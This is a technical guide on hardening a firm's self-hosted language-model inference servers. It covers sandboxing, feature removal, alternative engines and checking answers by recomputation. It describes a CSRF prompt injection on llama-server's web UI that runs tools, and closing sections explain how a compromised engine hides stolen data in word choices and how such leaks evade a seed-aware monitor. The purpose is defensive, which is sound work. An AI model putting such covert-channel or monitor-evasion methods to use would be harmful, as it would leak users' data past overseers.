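The firm can avoid most of this by keeping keys off the server. The administrator downloads models on another machine, so the server needs no Hugging Face token, and a separate machine can pull backups using its own stored password. Internal services should require the server to log in, as any other computer must, rather than grant it access based on its network address. The only secret left on the server is the API key shared by the gateway and the engine, which works nowhere else.

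When vLLM coordinates several nodes through Ray, a system for distributing Python programs, it copies all of the main process's environment variables to the other nodes, except for a few and any that the operator lists for exclusion. A token set on one machine can therefore end up on all of them.

### Read-only weights

The engine needs to read its weights but not change them. If the administrator mounts the model folder as read-only, an intruder can't leave behind an altered template or weights for the next start. The same applies to the engine's program files.

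vLLM's cache directories are more awkward, because vLLM writes compiled code there and runs it later. Only the engine's own user account should have access. A stricter solution is a temporary directory that disappears at each restart, and vLLM then has to compile everything again. For a server that restarts every two weeks, this seems a small price.

A restart then gives the firm a clean engine. Until the restart, the intruder can still change the copy of the weights in GPU memory, so read-only files don't prevent wrong answers.

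### Decoding images in a separate process

vLLM's image decoders share a process with everyone's prompts, but the firm can do the risky part of the decoding elsewhere. llama.cpp's security policy notes that the libraries which convert images and audio differ in how secure they are, and advises operators to isolate the model and process such inputs carefully beforehand.

The firm could build a small service that decodes each uploaded image, shrinks it if necessary and saves the pixels as a new PNG file. Only the new file goes to vLLM. An attack using a malformed JPEG2000 file would then hit this service, which has no GPU, no network access beyond the chat program, and no prompts in its memory. The service should start from a clean state for each image, or an intruder could collect invoices uploaded later.

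An attacker in control of this service could still send vLLM a malformed PNG, but to compromise vLLM they would need a second bug, in a decoder for a simpler format. The service also can't remove an instruction printed on an invoice, because the instruction is part of the picture.

### Separate engines for sensitive data

The measures described so far do little for tenants who share one engine. vLLM's developers say that the server doesn't isolate tenants from each other, and that cache_salt reduces some risks but doesn't provide isolation. When tenants' data must be kept separate, they recommend a dedicated instance for each tenant.

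This firm would need no extra memory for the weights, because it already runs four copies of the model on two GPUs each. The administrator can start one copy as an independent vLLM server for the personnel department, with its own user account, cache and two GPUs, and leave the other six GPUs to everyone else. The firm would lose some flexibility. The personnel department's GPUs would stand idle after its staff go home, even if sales is waiting, and the other departments would have a quarter less capacity all day.

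Eight GPUs can't run a separate engine of this size for each of ten departments. Personnel and perhaps the legal department have data that would justify a dedicated engine, and the other departments can share.

### Containers, filters, gVisor and virtual machines

Programs use files, networks and devices by making system calls, which are requests to the operating system's kernel. A bug in how the kernel handles one call can give an attacker control of the whole machine, so sandboxes are designed to limit which calls reach the host's kernel.

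| Sandbox | What separates the engine from the host | Cost in speed | GPU driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Its own view of files, processes and networks, on the host's kernel | Usually negligible | The host's, exposed to the engine |
| System-call filter | The host's kernel refuses calls that aren't permitted | Usually negligible | The host's, exposed to the engine |
| gVisor | A second kernel, running as an ordinary program, handles most calls | Simple calls 2.2 times slower, opening files up to 216 times (2019) | The host's, exposed to the calls gVisor passes on |
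| Virtual machine with its own GPU | A complete kernel of its own on partly simulated hardware | 0 to 2% with KVM (2014) | The virtual machine's own |

A GPU driver is a large piece of code that runs inside the kernel with full privileges, and the engine must constantly send it commands. A container needs access to the GPU's device files. A system-call filter has to permit ioctl, the general-purpose call that carries commands to the driver. The filter can check a command's number but not the data in memory that the command refers to. Google's gVisor sandbox forwards only the driver commands it supports, but those still reach the host's driver. An intruder who finds a memory-safety bug in that driver can break out of all three.

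With a virtual machine, the host passes the whole GPU to it, and the driver runs inside it. An intruder who exploits the same driver bug then controls a machine that contains little besides the engine they had already compromised. To go further, they would need a flaw in KVM, in the simulated devices, or in the GPU's hardware or firmware.

The speed figures for gVisor and virtual machines are old. Young, Zhu and colleagues measured gVisor in *The True Cost of Containing* (2019), and gVisor's developers have since made file access faster. Walters, Younge and colleagues tested virtual machines in *GPU Passthrough Performance* (2014) on GPUs that are now too outdated to be a practical choice for language models. Slow system calls should affect inference less than they affect a file server, because most of the work happens on the GPU. But in the GRIEF experiments, delays in one CPU program made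 every user wait, so the administrator should time the server with and without the sandbox before deciding whether to use it.

Containers also protect less if the operator copies a command without reading it. The example in Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication* publishes port 8000 without naming an address, which by default opens it on every network the host belongs to. The example also turns off the labels that SELinux, a Linux security system, uses to keep containers away from the host's files. Turning them off makes a first trial easier, but they should be on for a permanent server.

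For this firm, a sensible minimum is a container that runs under a non-administrator account with the standard system-call filter. The personnel engine should run in a virtual machine. Setting one up takes more work on servers whose GPUs are connected through a shared switch, because the administrator also has to divide the switch. gVisor suits the image decoder, which needs no GPU.

### llamafile on the laptops

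Few employees will set up a virtual machine on a laptop, but llamafile, a Mozilla.ai project that packs llama.cpp and a model into one executable file, can sandbox itself. Mozilla.ai's *Security* page describes two parts of this sandbox.

The first, pledge, restricts system calls and is on by default. On Linux it uses the kernel's own filter. The server can accept connections but can't open them, write files or start programs. An attacker who takes control of the server through a hostile GGUF file therefore has no direct way to receive data from it.

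The server can still read everything the user can read, including saved passwords. The second part limits this only if the user starts the server with `--confine-reads`. It uses Landlock, a Linux feature, to block access to all files outside chosen folders. The model's folder stays readable, along with everything else in it, so a model in the Downloads folder leaves the other downloads exposed.

On many laptops the sandbox won't be there at all:

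- Windows and macOS don't support it. llamafile notes this in its log and carries on.
- llamafile skips the sandbox whenever it uses a GPU, because drivers need device access that the filter can't describe. Mozilla.ai calls this the common case in production.
- Starting llamafile in the usual way, with a chat window and server in one process, skips it too. The user has to add --server.
- Distributed inference, server-side tools and a proxy for outside tools need outgoing connections, so llamafile permits these while still blocking new programs and writing.
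- On some network drives Landlock doesn't work, and llamafile then loads the model without the reading limits.

An employee with a Linux laptop can get the full protection by combining `--server`, `--gpu disable` and `--confine-reads`, but answers will be slower. The same flags are also useful for opening a doubtful GGUF file once. They don't help with a llamafile from a stranger, who could have removed the sandbox before distributing it.

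Ordinary llama-server has no such limits, and a local-only address doesn't protect it from the user's own browser. *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)* (Corona, 2026) shows that a link can open the server's chat page and submit a message the attacker wrote. If the user has enabled tools and allowed them to run without confirmation, the message can cause commands to run on the laptop. An API key doesn't help if the user has already entered it in the browser. The firm can start llama-server with --no-webui or leave tools off.

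### Four flaws against seven measures

The table shows how the measures affect attacks on four flaws in the firm's server, assuming nobody has installed the fixes and the affected features are on. "Limits" means the attack works but reaches less or does less lasting harm.

| Flaw | Gateway | No outbound network | No credentials | Read-only weights | Separate decoder | Engine per department | Virtual machine |
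|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video and image chain, CVE-2026-22778 | Prevents it for people without an account | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits it to the decoder | Limits | Limits |
| Code from a second repository, CVE-2025-66448 | Nothing | Prevents | Limits | Limits | Nothing | Nothing if all engines load the same model | Limits |
| eval() in the tool parser, CVE-2025-9141 | Nothing against a hostile invoice | Limits | Limits | Limits | Nothing | Limits | Limits |
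| GPU overflow that mixes results, CVE-2026-73558 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Limits it to one department | Nothing |

Blocking outbound network traffic gives the most protection for the least effort. It takes a single firewall rule and helps with every flaw that lets an attacker run code. The overflow can happen without an attacker, so running a separate engine is the only measure that helps with it.

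No measure in the table hides prompts from an intruder inside the engine, because the engine must hold prompts and weights in readable form to compute an answer. Attestation doesn't help, since it confirms which software started, not who controls it now. A virtual machine doesn't help either, because the intruder is inside it with the data. At Phala, a company that runs models for others, an attacker compromised a server that was processing requests for a DeepSeek model on 21 and 22 October 2026, and possibly until 8 November, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts*. The attacker also took application credentials from the virtual machines there.

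The firm can still reduce how many prompts an intruder finds by not logging them on its server. Together AI, another provider in the same report, lost stored samples of prompts from June and July after somebody got hold of a credential. Without a log, an intruder gets what passes through during the break-in and whatever is left in the cache. Employees should also keep passwords out of their prompts. In the test that exposed these providers, the security company Dragos planted decoy credentials in prompts, and strangers tried to log in with them.

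## Running less code or a different engine

Confining vLLM limits what an intruder can reach but doesn't remove the flaw that let them in. The firm could also try to reduce the number of flaws by switching off parts of its engine, or by replacing it with one that is small, written in a memory-safe language, or private.

### Switching features off

Several of vLLM's serious flaws were in features that many chat servers don't need. The video chain needed video input, the sparse-array flaw needed prompt embeddings, the eval() flaw needed one tool parser, and CVE-2025-47277 needed cache transfers between nodes. An engine without these features would have had none of the four flaws. The GPU overflow was in the engine's core, so removing features would not have prevented it.

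Disabling a feature protects less than removing it, because disabled code stays on the machine and is harmless only if every route to it checks the setting. trust_remote_code failed because at least one route did not. Option names change between versions, so the administrator should compare this table with the engine's help text.

| Feature | vLLM | llama.cpp |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Disable, with a limit of 0 for each kind in `--limit-mm-per-prompt` | Disable, by not loading the separate encoder file |
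| Tool-call parsing | Disable, by omitting `--enable-auto-tool-choice` | No build option of its own |
| Adapters | Disable, by omitting `--enable-lora` | Disable, by not loading any |
| Prompt embeddings | Disable, by omitting `--enable-prompt-embeds` | Not part of the server's API |
| Unused hardware | Remove most of it, by building for one kind of device | Remove, by compiling only the backend the machine needs |
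| RPC backend | Doesn't exist | Remove, by compiling without it |

Hardware support is the easiest part to remove. vLLM's README lists built-in support for Nvidia, AMD and Intel GPUs and several CPU families. Google's TPUs, Huawei's Ascend chips and others need plugins, which the firm can leave uninstalled. vLLM's Nvidia build also contains no compiled code for AMD GPUs, though it does include some Python files for them. A ready-made llama.cpp download may include backends the firm doesn't want, so the administrator has to compile llama.cpp without them or delete their library files.

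Because most of vLLM is Python, the administrator can also delete code from the container image. If the firm uninstalls OpenCV, for instance, a video request that gets past the setting ends in an error. But the server won't start if another part of vLLM needs the deleted code, and someone has to repeat the work after every update. Uninstalling OpenCV is probably worth trying, but deleting other code isn't.

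A firm can also move a feature into a separate program. A post on PyTorch's website describes SMG, a Rust gateway that prepares images and runs tools outside the engine. Its developers rewrote much of Hugging Face's image processing in Rust, and the gateway sends the resulting arrays to vLLM or SGLang. This keeps most image handling away from other people's prompts. However, the arrays travel over gRPC, so the firm would have to open vLLM's unprotected gRPC port to the gateway. For one server, the small image decoder is simpler.

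### Engines small enough to read

vLLM has roughly 530,000 lines of Python. Reading them at 200 lines an hour would take one person 2,650 hours, or well over a year of full-time work, while reading nano-vLLM at the same rate would take six hours.

nano-vLLM is a rewrite of vLLM's main ideas in about 1,200 lines of Python. Ecosyste.ms' *Nano vLLM*, a copy of the project's README from mid-2025, reports a test on a laptop GPU with 256 prompts and a model of 0.6 billion parameters. nano-vLLM produced 1,434 tokens per second and vLLM 1,362, a difference of 5%. So small a model favors the smaller engine, because the GPU finishes each step quickly and the Python code around it takes up more of the total time.

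Mini-SGLang, from SGLang's developers, is more useful as a server. It has about 5,000 lines of code, compared with nearly 300,000 in SGLang. LMSYS replayed 1,000 recorded requests to a 32-billion-parameter model on four data-center GPUs, and the two engines were almost equally fast. Both ran without prefix caching, so the test doesn't show how well Mini-SGLang reuses cached prefixes. Even so, most of SGLang's code evidently serves purposes other than making a single model run fast.

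| Engine | Size | Models | Hardware | Several users at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano-vLLM (mid-2025) | About 1,200 lines of Python | Qwen3 | Nvidia GPUs | No server, only batches of prompts |
| Mini-SGLang | About 5,000 lines of Python | Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 | Nvidia GPUs, on Linux | Yes |
| llama2.c | About 970 lines of C | Llama 2 | Processor only | No |
| ds4 (May 2026) | About 12,000 lines of C | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Apple GPUs | Requests wait in a queue |

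Smaller engines have less code mostly because they support fewer models, types of hardware and kinds of input. Mini-SGLang's *Supported models* lists only text models, so the engine can't run the firm's vision model.

The line counts also leave out dependencies. According to LMSYS, Mini-SGLang needs FlashInfer and SGLang's package of GPU routines. Someone who read all 5,000 lines would not have seen the code that reads and writes GPU memory, the kind of code that contained vLLM's batch overflow.

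llama2.c comes closer to being complete. Andrej Karpathy wrote it to show how a model works, and its main file has no dependencies, according to *llama2.c*, a page about the project. It is in C, so memory-safety bugs are possible, but a reviewer can check every access in a day. Nobody may be there to fix what the reviewer finds, though. Ecosyste.ms dates the last change to August 2024 and counts 191 open issues.

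### What happened to ds4

A small engine may grow over time. Salvatore Sanfilippo, known as antirez, who created the database Redis, published ds4 in May 2026. According to a post on DEV Community, where programmers publish their own articles, it has 12,000 lines of code. His first README, in *ds4.c*, describes an engine for a single model that loads only the GGUF files made for it. The engine computed one request at a time. A server that works this way can't mix up users within a batch, but when ten people send requests at once, the last one has to wait for nine answers.

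The code was also new. antirez called it alpha quality and warned that running it on the CPU instead of the GPU would crash the computer because of a bug in macOS. He also said he had written the code with a lot of help from GPT-5.5.

DwarfStar's *ds4*, a later copy of the README under the project's new name, describes an engine that supports several model families, images, Nvidia and AMD hardware, models split across two machines, and multiple users. On eight Nvidia L40S GPUs, the engine generated about 126 tokens per second for 16 sessions, or roughly eight per session, which is readable but slow for an office of 400. The developers now call it beta quality and warn of regressions.

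Each addition makes sense for the people who wanted it, and llama.cpp presumably grew the same way. An operator who chooses an engine because it is small should therefore record its line count at the start and decide then how much growth would be too much. Staying on the first version isn't a good alternative, since fixes go into later ones.

ds4 also stores part of its KV cache on disk if the user turns this on, so that it can resume long conversations. Those files contain the text of the prompts in readable form. An employee who left documents off the server for confidentiality could end up with copies in a cache folder on a laptop.

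### Engines in Rust

The safety of Rust engines depends less on somebody reading all the code. *mistralrs 0.8.1* describes one such engine, mistral.rs, which handles text, images, speech and embeddings. It builds on candle, Hugging Face's Rust library for running models, much as vLLM builds on PyTorch.

Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects ordinary code that could use memory after its owner has released it. In llama-server's sleep flaw, a request kept an old address while another part of the server released the model. Rust's compiler would reject such code, and the programmer would have to let the request share ownership of the model, which would keep the model in memory until the request finished.

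Rust checks array bounds while the program runs. For the file whose 20 × 13 = 260 bytes don't fit into an 8-bit number, a finished Rust program would still compute 4 by default, because it checks for integer overflow only in test builds. But it would stop with an error when it tried to copy 260 bytes into a 4-byte buffer. The attacker would get a crash instead of control of the machine, though on a shared server a crash can still interrupt everyone's answers.

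A Rust engine without a Python interpreter also can't run a publisher's Python code, so it doesn't need trust_remote_code. But a model with a new design won't run until someone has implemented that design in Rust.

Several kinds of fault remain:

- Rust has a keyword, `unsafe`, for code that the compiler can't fully check. candle's usual function for loading safetensors files needs it, because the function reads the weights directly from the file and another program could change them meanwhile. Ollama's use of Go's unsafe package shows what one such exception can cost.
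- GPU code is mostly in CUDA, where Rust's rules don't apply. rvLLM, a Rust rewrite of vLLM, consists of 23 Rust packages and 15 CUDA routines. An overflow in one of those routines could mix up users' results as it did in vLLM.
- Logic errors are as easy to make in Rust as in Python. The compiler doesn't know that /invocations needs a key, or that two departments shouldn't share a cached block.

An engine written in Rust can plausibly keep up with vLLM. rvLLM's developers report that their Rust engine produces 27% more tokens per second than vLLM with 32 requests at a time. They measured this themselves on 29 March 2026, with a small model and vLLM 0.11.0. vLLM had reached 0.18.0 that month, so the result is weak evidence about how current versions compare.

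The security gain from switching to a Rust engine is easier to predict for llama.cpp than for vLLM. Most of llama.cpp's published flaws are memory-safety bugs in ordinary C++ code, which safe Rust would have turned into crashes or compiler errors. vLLM's flaws are more often in Python code that runs something it shouldn't, or in GPU arithmetic. A short list of CVEs for a Rust engine is little evidence that it is secure, since OpenSSL's list was also short before people looked for flaws.

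### A private engine

The firm could also write its own engine or pay someone who has one. Writing one now takes much less work. antirez says he built ds4 in one week, which would have been impossible without GPT-5.5. A private engine can leave out any code the firm doesn't need, and an attacker can't search its source code for mistakes.

Keeping an engine's code secret helps less against attackers who can send it requests. In the GRIEF tests, the attacker couldn't see inside the server but could still stall or crash it. Secrecy also prevents outsiders, who report most of the flaws in vLLM and llama.cpp, from examining the code and reporting its flaws.

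Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how long faults can last in a private system. It covers three bugs that made the answers from its Claude models worse in August and September 2025.

One bug sent requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased the number of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had a much larger share of their requests misrouted than the average.

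Another bug came from a wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word.

The remaining bug was in a fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens, and a workaround for another problem had been hiding it. Engineers added the workaround in December 2024, after noticing that the TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token. This happened because some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens first. In late August 2025 the engineers fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the search bug. For certain batch sizes, the search returned completely wrong results, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

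Anthropic's tests missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Users began to report problems in early August, but their reports looked like the usual mix of complaints, and the company did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. They fixed the routing on 4 September, and the fix reached the last cloud platform two weeks later.

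None of these bugs was a break-in, and Anthropic doesn't report that any leaked data. One company's account of its own mistakes isn't enough to estimate how often private engines fail. Still, the routing bug lasted a month even though Anthropic has many engineers and millions of users who could notice a fault. If the firm's staff send 8,000 requests a day, a fault in 0.8% of them would spoil 64 answers a day, and nobody outside the firm would be looking for the cause if the engine were private.

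Buying access moves this work to a vendor, but the customer may hear little about it. Anthropic writes that it doesn't normally share this much detail. Its private system also depended on shared code, since the faulty search was in XLA, a compiler that other companies use.

### ShadowMQ

Shared code also limits what the firm would gain by moving to another open-source engine. The security company Oligo published the clearest example in *ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, November 2025).

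ZeroMQ is a library for sending messages between programs. Its Python version has a function, recv_pyobj(), that receives a message and unpickles it. In 2024, Oligo's researchers found that Meta's Llama Stack, a toolkit for running Meta's models, used this function on network connections that required no authentication, so anyone who could reach one could send a pickle message with commands in it. Meta fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-50050, which has two severity scores, 6.3 and 9.3, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers find serious AI bugs* (2025).

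The researchers then searched other engines and found almost the same code in five of them. The table gives each project's response as of November 2025.

| Project | Response |
|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | October 2024: replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM, CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025: replaced the affected V0 engine with V1 as the default |
| TensorRT-LLM (Nvidia), CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025: added a check that messages come from someone with a secret key |
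| Max Server (Modular), CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025: replaced pickle with msgpack |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft, for research) | No fix |

These repairs aren't equally strong. JSON and msgpack can hold data but not instructions, so a hostile message contains no code to run. Nvidia's check blocks senders who don't have the key, but someone who steals it could still send a hostile pickle if the engine still uses that format. vLLM's V1 engine also uses msgpack with ZeroMQ, according to *vLLM V1 EngineCore & IPC Architecture*, a description of its code. An operator who deliberately went back to V0 also got the old code.

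In SGLang, the vulnerable file begins "Adapted from vLLM". Lumelsky writes that Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang for its server. He gives no evidence of copying by Meta and Nvidia, whose programmers may have found the same convenient function independently. The function's documentation rarely warns about the danger, and he notes that AI coding tools repeat common examples whether or not they are safe. A firm that had an AI system write its private engine could therefore get the same flaw without copying a file.

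Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. Many other programs use ZeroMQ, so this isn't a count of vulnerable engines. Oligo also has a commercial interest, because it sells a product that detects such attacks. But its main finding doesn't depend on the count. A firm that read about vLLM's flaw in May 2025 and switched to SGLang for safety would have left a project that had dealt with the flaw for one that still hadn't fully done so six months later.

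Other engines also share code. Mini-SGLang and vLLM both use FlashInfer. ds4 contains number formats, CPU code and some GPU routines from llama.cpp, and part of candle's GPU code for compressed weights also comes from llama.cpp. To check for shared code before switching, an administrator can search the new engine's source for "adapted from", `recv_pyobj` and `pickle.loads`, and compare the two engines' lists of dependencies. This takes about an hour, but it won't find code that somebody copied without saying so.

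Running two engines side by side doesn't reduce the risk of a break-in either, because an attacker can choose the weaker one. A second engine is more useful as a standby. If a flaw in the first has no fix or workaround, the firm can switch to the second for a few days, as long as it doesn't contain the same flawed code.

### What the firm should run

For the server, the firm should keep vLLM and switch off the features it doesn't use. The firm needs image input and one tool parser for the ledger, but not video, audio, adapters, prompt embeddings or cache transfers between machines. Mini-SGLang and nano-vLLM can't run its model, and an engine without batching would keep 400 people waiting. A private engine would need a team the firm doesn't have.

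mistral.rs is the most interesting alternative, but it would have to pass the same overnight tests with the firm's own model and number of users. If it does, it is probably a better standby than SGLang, since it doesn't depend on PyTorch or on Python code copied from vLLM. The administrator should still search its GPU code for borrowed routines.

On the laptops, the firm should use llama.cpp, compiled for each type of laptop with one GPU backend and no RPC. The case for Rust is stronger there, because the main danger is a hostile file that exploits a memory-safety bug. But the firm already removes most of that danger by converting its own GGUF files, and llama.cpp runs on more kinds of laptop. DwarfStar doesn't suit a mixed set of laptops, because it loads only the few large models prepared for it and is mainly for Macs with 64 GB of memory or more and for certain Nvidia and AMD machines.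 Smaller Macs can run it by reading weights from the disk as they go. For someone who regularly has to open GGUF files from strangers, mistral.rs in a sandbox is the better choice, even if some of those models won't run.

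## Checking the engine's answers and the software that produced them

Whichever engine the firm runs, nobody reads most of its answers closely enough to notice a wrong one. The overnight tests use only invented prompts, but the administrator can also check real answers by having a second engine recompute some of them. Before sending a server anything, a client can use attestation to check which software the server has started.

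### Recomputing a sample of answers

A good way to check an answer is to give a second engine both the prompt and the answer, and have it compute the probability of each token in the answer. If part of the answer came from somebody else's request, many tokens in that part should have very low probabilities. This works better than sending the prompt alone to the second engine and comparing the two texts, because one different token can change everything after it.

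Checking an answer takes less work than writing it. An engine runs the model once for each token it writes, but it can read many tokens of a finished text in one run. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues estimate in *DiFR* (2025) that a GPU reads three to five times as many tokens per second as it writes. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes training a model on answers from computers the project didn't control, gives a figure of up to 100 times, but this probably compares the waiting time for a single batch of answers rather than the total work.

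The checker needs the weights, the full prompt and the sampling settings. The firm has all of these because its model is open-weight.

### Why honest engines disagree

The rounding differences that GRIEF has to ignore come from the order of additions, which other people's requests can change on a busy server. To process a token, the model adds up contributions from all the tokens before it. With few requests, the GPU can split one long text among several of its processing units and add their partial sums at the end. With many requests, it may split each text into fewer pieces. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) gives an example from real GPU code in which the batch size determines the number of pieces.

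Using a different type of GPU, or two GPUs instead of one, can also change the order. Mixture-of-experts models may magnify the effect, because they send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks and a tiny difference can change which ones. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters ran the same prompt 1,000 times with randomness off and produced 80 different answers.

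Engines also differ in their default settings. *The Silent Hyperparameter* ran the same weights in five engines, one request at a time and without randomness. On a set of school arithmetic problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 78.3% in vLLM, 78.2% in llama.cpp and 61.9% in Ollama. Ollama's answers differed from those of the reference, Hugging Face's transformers library, on 27% of the questions. The same model's vulnerability to prompts designed to get harmful answers varied by 8.9 percentage points across engines. The researchers attribute such differences partly to numerical shortcuts and partly to defaults in how the engines process token scores. An administrator who uses a second engine to check the first must therefore match these settings beforehand, or most of the differences found will come from the defaults.

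### Deterministic inference

If an engine always added numbers in the same order, any difference between results would be a reason to investigate. vLLM's batch-invariant setting is meant to keep that order fixed. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the setting in vLLM 0.28.0 on a single GPU by comparing the complete list of token scores bit for bit. The table shows how many pairs of results were identical when they changed one condition at a time. FA3 and Triton are two sets of GPU routines for the same calculation.

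| Engine and model | Other requests in the batch (of 296) | Prompt split differently (of 90) | Token written or read back (of 384) | Cached text reused (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM default, Llama 3.1 8B | 177 | 49 | 53 | 3 |
| vLLM batch-invariant, Llama 3.1 8B | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| vLLM default, Gemma 3 4B | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| vLLM batch-invariant with FA3, Gemma 3 4B | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
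| vLLM batch-invariant with Triton, Gemma 3 4B | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| Vosti, either model | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

The setting always worked for the Llama model but often failed for Gemma. For recomputation, the "written or read back" column matters most because a checker reads back what the server wrote. Qin and colleagues caution that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug, because a difference in the last bit of a score rarely changes the chosen token. But an administrator who assumed that the setting guaranteed identical results would get thousands of false alarms with Gemma.

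Determinism also makes a server slower. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed determinism cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%, because every request in the batch had to use the slower routines. *CoRun* (2026) describes a way to keep most of the fast routines by padding batches to the same shape. Vosti, the engine that Qin and colleagues wrote, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generates tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, though more slowly than vLLM's default mode. But it runs on only one GPU and the firm's model needs two, so the firm can't use it. For now, the firm's check has to tolerate some rounding differences, and the administrator must decide how much.

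### Thresholds in TOPLOC and DiFR

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares numbers from inside the model. For every 32 tokens, the server saves the 128 largest values from the model's last layer, packed into 258 bytes. It saves the largest values because rounding affects them least. The checker recomputes the values and rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 have a different order of magnitude, or if their digits differ too much on average.

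In tests with several GPU types and different attention routines, honest runs had at most 28 such mismatches. When the researchers secretly added a short instruction to praise tacos, there were at least 67. The method made no mistakes in these tests, but this slightly overstates its accuracy because Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after looking at the same error statistics. They also expect small changes to a prompt, or weights stored in 8 bits, to be much harder to detect.

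TOPLOC has a gap that matters when someone else runs the server. A dishonest provider can have a cheap model write the answer, then run the text through the promised model to get valid numbers. Karvonen and colleagues closed this gap by checking how the server chose each token. vLLM draws a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, which the client can set. With the same seed, the checker gets the same random numbers and can predict nearly every token. More than 98% matched exactly in their tests. For each token, the checker computes

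gap = (s₁ + T·g₁) − (s₂ + T·g₂),

where s is a token's score according to the checker, g its random number and T the temperature, which sets the amount of randomness. The subscript 1 stands for the token the checker would have chosen and 2 for the one the server returned. If the two totals are 12.31 and 12.29, the gap is 0.02 and rounding could explain it. If they are 12.31 and 8.31, rounding almost certainly can't. GRIEF's replay check works on a similar principle with randomness off.

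The researchers averaged the gaps over many tokens and measured how well the averages separated honest servers from altered ones, allowing 1% false alarms. They could reliably identify a model with 4-bit weights after about 300 tokens, and a KV cache compressed to 8 bits after 1,000 to 5,000. For one mixture-of-experts model, they could use the average to distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the correct 1.0 when the checker had the same hardware as the server, but not when the honest runs came from different types of GPU. A variant that compares compressed values from inside the model needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. The engine has to save those values for this variant, while the token check works with an unmodified vLLM.

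These figures apply to changes that affect every answer. If vLLM's GPU overflow put some of another user's data into one answer in a thousand, an average over thousands of tokens would hardly move. To catch that, the administrator has to judge each answer separately. Counting mismatches isn't enough, because *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found at least one in 41% to 87% of honest answers, depending on the model. Mismatches were common where two tokens were nearly tied and rare where one was far ahead. The threshold should therefore depend on the widest gap in an answer, and the administrator has to measure a few thousand honest answers to set it. All these tests used text, so a firm with a vision model has to include images when it calibrates the threshold.

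### Data hidden in word choices

A compromised engine can hide stolen data in ordinary-looking answers by choosing between equally plausible words according to a code. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues designed a monitor to detect such leaks by collecting weak evidence over many answers.

In a simplified version of the monitor, suppose 10% of honest answers contain a wide mismatch, meaning one with a gap above some set width. The monitor starts with a value of 1, then multiplies it by 2.8 after each answer with a wide mismatch and by 0.8 after each answer without one. It raises an alarm if the value reaches 200. On honest traffic the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the value doesn't tend to grow. If wide mismatches begin to occur in half of the answers, the value typically passes 200 after about 13 answers. The chance that an honest server triggers the alarm is at most 1 in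 200, however long the monitor runs. The researchers allow another 0.5% for errors in calibration, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

When the attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor raised the alarm after a median of 6 to 14 answers on all four models tested, and it never did so on honest traffic. An attacker who knew the seed could limit the changes to near-ties, and on two of the models the monitor caught fewer than 2% of those leaks within 250 answers. The firm would face an attacker who knows the seed, because vLLM receives it with each request. At 0.03 bits per token, about the highest rate that went unnoticed, an employee who receives 20 answers of 500 tokens a day would get 300 bits (38 bytes) a day, which is enough for a password but too slow for stealing documents.

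### How many answers to check

Suppose a fault or an intruder alters a share f of all answers, and a check recognizes an altered answer with probability d. If the administrator checks n answers chosen at random, the chance of detecting at least one alteration is

1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ.

With f = 0.1%, d = 0.9 and n = 3,000, fd is 0.0009 and the chance is about 93%. The firm, which handles 8,000 requests a day, would reach 3,000 checks in ten days by checking 300 a day. If the fault affects 1% of answers, 300 checks give the same 93% chance. If it affects only 0.01%, 3,000 checks give a 24% chance.

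The formula assumes that each check succeeds or fails independently of the others, which may not be true. A check with d = 0.9 might catch nine kinds of alteration every time and never catch the tenth. If the server has the tenth kind, more checks won't help. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) tested an attacker who knew the threshold and chose forgeries that stayed below it. Three of 15 got through when the checker recomputed each result once, and two of 15 when it recomputed each result more than once, a difference that could be due to chance. The formula also requires that the engine has no way to detect which answers the chat program will check, so the program should choose which ones to check only after receiving them.

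False alarms will outnumber real ones. If the check wrongly flags 1% of honest answers and 0.1% of answers are altered, 3,000 checks produce about 30 false alarms and 2.7 real detections. Someone would have to look at roughly 33 answers to find about three altered ones. A stricter threshold reduces this work but also lowers d, so the administrator should recalculate the detection chance after changing the threshold.

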